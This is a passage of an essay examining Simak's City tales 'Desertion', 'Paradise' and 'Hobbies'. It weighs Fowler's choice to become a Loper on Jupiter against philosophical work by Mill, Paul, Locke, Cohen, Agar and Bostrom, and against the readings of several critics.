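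Lopers do very well on this test. Dozens of men have gone out from the stations, but only Fowler has come back, and he longs to return. Towser, who has lived as both a dog and a Loper, would rather die than be a dog again. They also value Jupiter for more than its comforts. In "Desertion", Fowler is standing by a waterfall of ammonia when he suddenly finds in his head a formula for a metal that could withstand the planet's pressure, although he knows nothing about metals.

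Mill, however, wanted judges who could appreciate both lives equally, and it is doubtful that Fowler could do so in either body. As a man, he has only blurred memories of Jupiter. As a Loper, he remembered being human, but he had spent his last years as a human sending men out of a dome to what he thought were their deaths, and Towser remembered fleas and bad teeth. A happily married farmer in good health might have compared the two lives differently, but as far as we know, nobody like that has lived both. Fowler says the other men stayed because they couldn't bear to be human again. He is probably right, but no scene shows him meeting any of them, and he may be reasoning from his own case.

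A sceptic could add that Lopers approve of being Lopers only because the converter has given them minds that approve of it. A drug addict has tried life with and without the drug, but nobody takes his preference as final. Mill thought that people who sank from higher pleasures into lower ones had lost their fragile capacity for the higher. The sceptic can similarly reply to Fowler that Lopers may have lost the capacity for something human and so don't miss it.

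Fowler still prefers Jupiter when he has a human brain again. This counts against the sceptic, though an addict's craving also outlasts the drug. The formula for the metal would be much better evidence, because an engineer who had never felt Fowler's joy could test it, but Fowler brought none of that knowledge home. If he had added a line of the formula when he wrote his name on the camera lens, the World Committee could have examined something besides his feelings.

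Fowler's return also suggests that he wasn't lost in pleasure, since he gave it up to tell other people where to find it. But he took five years to come back, and when he accuses himself of cowardice outside the dome, Simak describes the accusation as a distant human voice trying to invade his Loper self. None of the other men returned even to say that they were alive. So Lopers may care less about the people they leave behind, and anybody with a family would want to know that before going.

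### Choosing without knowing

The American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In one of her examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire, and friends who have already accepted are delighted and urge you to join them. People usually make a big decision by imagining each outcome and choosing the one they expect to prefer. Paul argues that this is impossible here. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and because becoming one will also change what you care about, it isn't clear whether you should go by your current preferences or your later ones.

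Even with the Juwain philosophy, Fowler's listeners would be in much the same position. It could pass on his longing but not the experience behind it, and they could not learn from it whether they would be right to want that experience too.

Paul thinks a person may reasonably choose such a change to discover what the new life is like and who she will become, and may also reasonably decline it. This motive fits the story rather well, since Fowler and Towser talk about everything they still have to find out when they decide not to go back. But it doesn't support Fowler's belief that he must show everyone the way, because somebody who lacked that curiosity would make no mistake by staying at home.

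Unlike Paul's vampires, Lopers can change back. This protects anyone who hates being a Loper, but not someone who loves it for bad reasons, because the Loper decides whether to return. A traveller who agreed beforehand to come back after a month and choose again as a human would probably return like Fowler, miserable and only dimly aware of why, and choose Jupiter. Her friends would still not know whether she had learnt something or merely acquired a craving.

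This reasoning doesn't work for small children. Tyler Webster has a son young enough to want a kaleidoscope, and parents like him would have to convert their children or abandon them. A child who became a Loper at three would never know human life well enough to compare the two. Webster and Fowler don't discuss this. In "Hobbies", the next tale, a historian hints that the travellers left behind some of the people who remained, but doesn't say which ones.

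### Whether Fowler survives the change

If conversion destroys Fowler and creates a happy animal with his memories, the animal's happiness does Fowler no good. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person continues as long as his consciousness of his past continues, whatever body he has. On that view, Fowler survives conversion. He and Towser remember their old lives and recognise each other at once, and Towser's affection is unchanged, but Fowler can now feel it directly. Fowler believes he is using the whole of his own mind for the first time.

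Simak is more cautious and introduces him in "Paradise" as the creature that had been Kent Fowler. The change may go further with time. Soon after leaving the dome, Fowler tells Towser that they are still partly creatures of Earth and are only beginning to learn. After three thousand years, a Loper might remember little or nothing of his human life.

When Fowler becomes human again, he loses his Loper abilities and almost everything he knew as a Loper, and keeps little except homesickness. By Locke's standard, he seems to survive this change less fully than he survived becoming a Loper, so Towser may not be exaggerating much when he compares going back to dying.

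The converter complicates the question because it can restore Fowler's human body but doesn't quite restore the man he was. Fowler fears that the wrong pattern would bring him out as Smith or Pelletier, as though the pattern made the person. But he returns remembering a little of Jupiter, which no record of his old body could have contained, so something else must pass through the machine as well. Elmer senses it when he finds Fowler human but not completely, and Webster supposes that Fowler has kept part of his Loper personality.

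### The end of humankind without a killing

Sýkora (2021), in *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, calls the departure for Jupiter a "hedonistic suicide". He compares it with a prediction by the biochemist Ladislav Kováč, who expects people to need ever stronger pleasures, to prefer a virtual world to the real one and to put their energy into enjoyment instead of having children. But if Fowler is a fair example, the people who go to Jupiter neither die nor retreat into an illusion. The waterfall is real, and they perceive it better than humans can. Kováč's virtual world is closer to "Hobbies", where people on Earth spend centuries in artificial dreams.

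A species can therefore end while all its members are alive and flourishing. Each person leaves for a good reason and nobody kills anyone, but eventually there are no human beings. The people who would have been born later never exist, so they cannot object, although some philosophers would count their absence as a loss. If anything else has gone wrong, it must be because humankind is worth preserving for its own sake.

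The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for thinking so in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something more valuable. On this view, a sculptor who melts down a good statue to cast a slightly better one has failed to value the first statue properly. Webster says something similar at the second meeting. He admits that human life may be worth little beside life on Jupiter, but answers that it is man's life, and what man has made of himself. This argument is better than the one he makes in the garden because it doesn't depend on humans one day overtaking the Lopers.

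Cohen allowed that other reasons could outweigh this one, and in Webster's case they are strong. One of Cohen's examples was his Oxford college, which people can preserve by mending the roof and electing new fellows. To preserve humankind, people and their descendants would have to give up thousands of years of a life that both Webster and Fowler consider better. A person might admirably do this out of love for human life, but it is hard to see how he could demand it of others.

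The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar has a different objection. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond their present limits. He argues that an experience may be valuable for members of one species but not another, so a posthuman's enthusiasm for his own life doesn't prove that we would gain by sharing it. If he is right, we could discount much of Fowler's testimony. But one of the first things Fowler and Towser enjoy on Jupiter is each other's company, which they had valued on Earth and which improves once they can talk. Agar's objection is more convincing about the rest of human life. Fowler hoped in "Desertion" to find civilisations that would make the human one look ridiculous, but he mentions none in either conversation with Webster, and he never describes Lopers raising children or making anything.

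The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended human enhancement in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He argued that posthumans could have dignity without taking any away from humans, and that people need not accept all their natural traits, since some are harmful. On this view, someone who leaves for Jupiter is not betraying what was best in him.

Sýkora quotes a passage from "Desertion" beside a remarkably similar one from a later essay by Bostrom, "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). Both describe sharper minds and a beauty that no human being could imagine. But Bostrom's posthuman still listens to music, far better than Mozart's, and speaks a language that developed from English. He has kept his culture, whereas Fowler has left his behind and can't put his news into human words. Bostrom also hoped for a society with room for both humans and posthumans. Simak's Lopers live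 on Jupiter, and "Hobbies" mentions no contact between them and Earth after the departure.

People can accept both Bostrom's argument, which is a good reason to let any one person leave, and Cohen's, which is a good reason to be sorry if everyone does. We often regret what others have every right to do, as when a village's young people move away one by one and its school closes.

### "Hobbies"

Simak published "Hobbies" in November 1946, five months after "Paradise", and set it a thousand years later. About five thousand people live in Geneva, where machines and robots produce enough for millions. They have no government because there is nothing worth stealing, and they have no use for money. Religion has died out, and couples stay together only as long as they like. Randall goes round with a gang of robots offering to remodel his neighbours' houses, and Ballantree invents drinks. Jon Webster,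 who is nearly sixty, has spent twenty years researching a history of the city, though he knows nobody will read it.

In his book, Jon explains that five thousand people had neither the skills nor the will to continue the work of millions, so they gave up and amused themselves. Human life became "a senseless paradise", in the English text that Fletcher Vredenburgh quotes in Black Gate. Jon also blames the Juwain philosophy, which ended foolish quarrels but made people so honest with themselves that they could see how useless their efforts were. He thinks they needed a little false courage. The philosophy hasn't made them take an interest in one another either. Jon believes that if he went from house to house, his neighbours would understand him and then put what he said out of their minds.

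Sara, the mother of his son, has painted three pictures that nobody wanted. She comes to say goodbye before taking the Sleep, in which people lie in tanks and dream a life they have chosen in advance. She will sleep for two hundred years.

Geneva shows that leaving Earth was not only the travellers' business. Each departure left Earth a little emptier, and although none did noticeable harm by itself, together they ruined the life that the remaining people might have had. This doesn't prove that the travellers chose badly. "Hobbies" has no scene on Jupiter, and Geneva is so dreary that one wonders why the last five thousand don't follow, which Simak doesn't explain.

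Robots also suffered when people left for Jupiter. People scrapped most of the older robots in favour of newer models and abandoned others that would have been useless there. The abandoned ones now live in camps and build machines for reasons of their own. Jenkins can be lonely and can remember being loved, so if the scrapped robots were anything like him, the end of humankind involved some killing.

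Nobody in "Hobbies" mentions Tyler Webster. Jon remembers scraps of family legend about an old man in a wheelchair waiting for his son to come back from the stars, and about a curse on the house for losing Juwain's philosophy. The dogs tell stories of Bruce Webster, of Grant and of the first dog who talked. Fowler is missing from these memories too. A dog called Ebenezer reflects that most people went to Jupiter long ago and stopped being men. Jenkins, who put Joe's call through to Geneva, shares Tyler's suspicion and thinks of the Juwain philosophy as a trap that destroyed the race.

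Jon visits the old house, where the dogs are trying to befriend wolves and have learnt to hear creatures in other dimensions. Ebenezer touches Jon's hand, and Jon's warts disappear. Jenkins begs for people to come back and lead the dogs. Jon asks whether people might take over again and make servants of the dogs and robots. Jenkins agrees that they might, but says that both have been servants before and that man is wise.

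Because of this answer, Jon returns to Geneva and burns his notes, along with an old map that had led him to a forgotten defence vault. He throws the switch in the vault, which seals the city under a grey dome, and goes to lie near Sara in the Sleep for ever, without dreams. In *Hobbies*, an extract from his book on Simak, Ewald says that Jon no longer thinks his species worthy to lead the dogs, and quotes Jon's fear of "the stale breath of man's thinking".

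Jon has a better reason than Tyler had, because the dogs already exist and people might dominate them. In the next tale, "Aesop", one of the few humans living among the animals invents the bow and kills a robin with it. But Tyler let Fowler go, whereas Jon locks up five thousand people without asking any of them and destroys the means of freeing them. They had not left the city for centuries, so he could have tried explaining first. He tells himself that if they escape, they will have earned the right to rule the world again.

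The Dogs' commentator on this tale finds Man lonely and pitiable but not without glory, and thinks it typical that he ends with a noble act, becoming a god by sacrificing himself. This describes Jon fairly well but ignores the people he shut in with him. The commentator also reports that two Dog scholars disagree about the tale. Tige thinks it proves that Man really did suffer some misfortune. Rover thinks the storyteller has given human culture its logical end, since no culture can survive without great purposes and some natural stability. Rover's moral fits Geneva but not the world of "Paradise", which has been at peace for generations and has a ship almost ready for Centauri, and which people leave because they hear of a better one.

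### Simak's horror of war and the critics

Their decision to leave such a peaceful world is surprising, given what Simak said about writing *City*. Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate, describes a 1976 introduction in which Simak recalled the horror "that men would inflict on one another", with the war in Europe and the prospect of nuclear war in mind. Vredenburgh quotes him as saying that he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". According to Sharp, he also told an interviewer that he couldn't bear a future dominated by humans. Such a writer might have had people destroy themselves in a war, but in "Paradise" they have given up killing before they leave. Their leaving therefore can't easily be a punishment for violence, though it may express Simak's wish to be rid of human nature altogether.

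Critics disagree about whether the departure is a fulfilment or a loss. Kelly thinks the men and dogs on Jupiter find the higher reality longed for in the best science fiction, and sees "a whiff of tragedy" in the people who never find it. Vredenburgh, less sympathetic to the travellers, says that humanity, for all its boldness, will give up everything "for an immediate heaven". EBSCO's summary calls Tyler Webster's fears warranted. Nearly everyone did leave, as he feared, but that doesn't settle whether he was right to dread it.

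Sýkora believes that duty always overrides utilitarian reasoning in Simak, and that the central idea of "Paradise" is that it would be better to let humanity die out than to kill one man. But Webster puts the gun away because he fears the consequences. Sýkora also suspects that John W. Campbell at first rejected "Desertion" because he disliked the idea of people giving up their humanity. If that was his objection, he soon dropped it, since he printed the story in 1944 and then bought a sequel in which almost everyone prepares to give up being human.

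In *After Humanity*, Canavan (2016) finds a hidden humanism beneath the pessimism of *City*, and "Paradise" partly supports this reading. The pleasures Fowler praises on Jupiter are companionship and understanding, which people on Earth already wanted. He also comes home because a human voice inside him says he should have returned long before.
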